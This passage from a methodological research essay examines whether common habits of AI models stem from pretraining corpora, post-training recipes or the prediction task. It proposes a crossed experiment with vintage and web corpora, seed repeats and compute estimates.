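Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 5 percentage points and each cell in the first example has three independent runs. The difference between the two recipe averages then has a standard error of 5 × √(1/6 + 1/6), or about 2.9 points. The 4-point difference between recipes would be indistinguishable from chance, but the 32-point difference between corpora would be obvious.

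The runs have to be independent from the start of pretraining. If there is only one base model per corpus, every assistant built on it shares the chance effects of that pretraining run. Repeating the fine-tuning gives a more precise estimate of the recipe effect, but it can't show how much of the apparent corpus effect is due to chance in pretraining.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured some of this variation in *DataDecide*. For some corpora, accuracy on most tests had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points across repeated runs of a model with a billion parameters. Habits may vary more, as the cognitive biases in cross-tuned models did. Occasionally a whole run turns out badly. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) excludes a Pythia model if its prediction loss on recent text is more than 0.01 nats per byte above the median of its group. Researchers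 should choose such a rule before they see the results, because dropping one run out of three can change an average considerably.

### Getting an answer from a base model

Measuring base models would show what pretraining contributes before post-training begins. But researchers have to write a prompt that gets an answer out of them, and the prompt can create the behavior being measured. When Fortier and colleagues gave base models examples of metaphors about nature, the models' own metaphors shifted toward images such as mist, seeds and fog. The researchers left base models out when they compared training stages because the necessary prompts would have made the comparison unfair.

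A prompt can also fail to reveal a model's tendency if the model doesn't give an answer. In Yao and colleagues' tests, the Mistral base model wrote no answer letter on up to a tenth of the four-option questions. A researcher who counted only written answers would therefore be comparing models on different sets of questions.

Some of the prompt's influence cancels out if researchers change only one thing in it, as Yao and colleagues did when they added a user's opinion. They also ran base models in the chat format and post-trained models in the plain format. The format neither created nor removed the sycophancy, but it accounted for part of the extra confidence of the post-trained Qwen2.5 and Mistral models.

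Another option is to teach every base model the answer format. Tice and colleagues did this by including a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions near the end of pretraining, which makes all the models a little less "base", but equally so. They also averaged the results over eight versions of each prompt.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) relies less on the wording of a prompt. It took a direction associated with the assistant persona from the internal states of post-trained Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, then added it to the internal states of their base versions. When the base models completed openings about their own purpose and traits, the added direction made them write more like helpful people. The paper infers that the assistant persona comes mainly from helpful human characters in the pretraining text. However, because the direction came from post-trained models, the experiment shows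 that a base model can use it, but not that the base model would behave this way without it.

### AI-written text in base models

The other threat is that a recent base model may already have learned post-training habits from AI-written text on the web. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) used automatic detection on English-language pages from Common Crawl. According to TechRadar's *The death of the human web*, almost 10% of a sample of 10,000 pages had signs of AI authorship, as did 35% of those published since ChatGPT's launch. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) also put the share at about 35% of new websites by mid-2025.

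Detectors make mistakes in both directions, as Pew acknowledges, and developers don't train on a random sample of pages. But even a small share could matter. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the training text greatly changed how models expected an AI to behave.

In the additive model, contamination causes part of the recipe effect to be counted as a corpus effect, because models can now learn from web text a habit that began in one developer's post-training. To detect this, researchers need a third corpus of web text from before ChatGPT. The difference between historical text and the older web would mostly reflect human writing, while the difference between the older and the recent web would include the influence of chatbots, along with newer events and websites.

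Two models can also share earlier training without this being obvious. *Wieszcz-XIX* notes that Bielik, one of the modern Polish base models it uses for comparison, is Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with further pretraining on Polish. Comparing Bielik with Qwen would therefore reveal little about whether separate training leads to the same result.

### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would cross unlike corpora with unlike recipes. It would need at least the following:

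- Three English corpora of equal size, consisting of historical text, web text from before ChatGPT and recent web text. One extra model would learn from the older web text with artificial scanning errors added, to show how much those errors matter.
- Two or more recipes that share no teacher model, judge or examples. One could use responses taken from historical documents, as Luo and colleagues did, with human judges. Another could use modern chatbots as both teachers and judges.
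- Every recipe applied to every corpus. This includes giving the chatbot recipe to the historical model, which vintage projects usually try to avoid.
- At least three pretraining seeds per corpus, each with its own post-training runs.
- The same architecture throughout, plus a few repeats with another one.

The experiment needs to control for architecture, which may matter more than the data. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models and found that architecture family predicted similar representations better than developer or data source did. However, the models' data and architecture varied together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

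Finding a judge without modern habits is harder. Levine and colleagues hope to use their vintage base models as judges once these are large enough. Until then, human raters could judge, although they have modern tastes too.

Models in other languages would test whether a habit is specific to English. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model trained from scratch on pre-modern works, which have almost nothing in common with the English web. But post-training the model on translated instructions could give it the translator's habits, so the first comparisons should use only the base model.

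The experiment should measure representations and behavior in the same models. For representations, researchers could give the models sentences about weather, family or farming, which all the corpora cover. For behavior, they could use the existing tests of metaphors, sycophancy and cognitive biases, recording the probabilities the models assign to fixed answers wherever possible.

Representations need a slightly different analysis because similarity belongs to a pair of models. One can place each pair on a scale between chance and the similarity of models that differ only in seed:

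share of likeness kept = (similarity of the pair − chance) / (similarity across seeds − chance)

Suppose the similarity score expected by chance is 0.2, models with different seeds score 0.8, and models with different corpora score 0.5. The models with different corpora then have (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2), or half, of the above-chance similarity found between models that differ only in seed.

### What each explanation predicts

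The next table gives idealized, invented results for a habit that people show 10% of the time. Recipe A is the one most developers use today, and recipe B shares nothing with it.

| Cause | Web, recipe A | Web, recipe B | Historical, recipe A | Historical, recipe B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction task | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Shared corpus | 60 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Shared training practice | 60 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
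| Web text and recipe A together | 60 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If all four assistants and the base models scored 60, the prediction task would be the likely cause. If the assistants scored 60 but the base models scored only 10 under several fair prompts, the cause would more likely be something common to all assistant training, perhaps the requirement to follow instructions.

If the prediction task makes models' representations similar, the fraction of similarity that remains when models are trained on different corpora should stay near 1. If the shared corpus is responsible, that fraction should fall sharply. If shared training practice is responsible, the fraction should be low for base models and rise after they go through the same training recipe.

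Real results would probably fall between these patterns and could differ from one habit to another, so researchers would report the size of each effect with its uncertainty. Failing to detect a recipe effect would mean little unless the experiment had enough runs to detect one large enough to matter.

### What open models make affordable

Researchers could do part of this experiment now without any pretraining. The weights of talkie, its chat version and its twin's base model are all on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Comparing the two base models' representations requires only running them on the same sentences. Fine-tuning each base model with both of two recipes would take four runs, or twelve with three seeds each. These runs would give a good estimate of the recipe effect and a first estimate of the interaction. The corpus effect would remain less certain, because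 there is only one pretraining run per corpus.

Open model collections can supply the missing information about how much models differ by chance. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty pretraining runs and provides downloadable checkpoints for different seeds. DataDecide contains 1,050 models of up to a billion parameters, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes and three seeds. At the largest size, all three seeds finished training, but at the smaller sizes the second and third stopped after a quarter of the training.

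All 25 DataDecide corpora come from modern sources, so comparing them can't show the effect of the modern web as a whole. But they are well suited to studying contamination. One corpus comes from a Common Crawl archive of April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. Another, Dolma, comes both with and without the Flan instruction data. In a third case, Magnusson and colleagues selected web pages with a filter trained on an early version of Tülu 3's data. Without training new models, researchers could check whether the instruction data or the filter makes base models more like chatbots.

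Researchers could also test the effect of AI-written text without training a new model from scratch. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit. Researchers could therefore continue training two copies of talkie's base model, one on chatbots' answers to a set of questions and the other on people's answers to the same questions. If only the first copy developed chatbot habits, contamination would be a sufficient cause. Adding text late in training can't remove the influence of text the model was already trained on, so a web model with extra historical training is no substitute for a vintage one.

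The full experiment requires pretraining. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, and each run took roughly 20,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Three corpora with three seeds each would take nine such runs, or 180,000 chip-hours. Training computation is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens needs about one thirty-eighth as much. At the same efficiency, that is around 530 chip-hours per run and 4,700 for all nine. Training on 100 billion tokens would take about two passes over Luo and colleagues' 54 billion tokens of historical text.

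Small models are a reasonable place to start, but they may miss some effects. Magnusson and colleagues used models with 150 million parameters to predict which of two corpora would produce the better billion-parameter model, and they were right about 80% of the time. They were predicting accuracy on standard tests, and useful predictions required much larger models for some tests than for others. Habits that depend on holding a conversation may appear only in models with several billion parameters.
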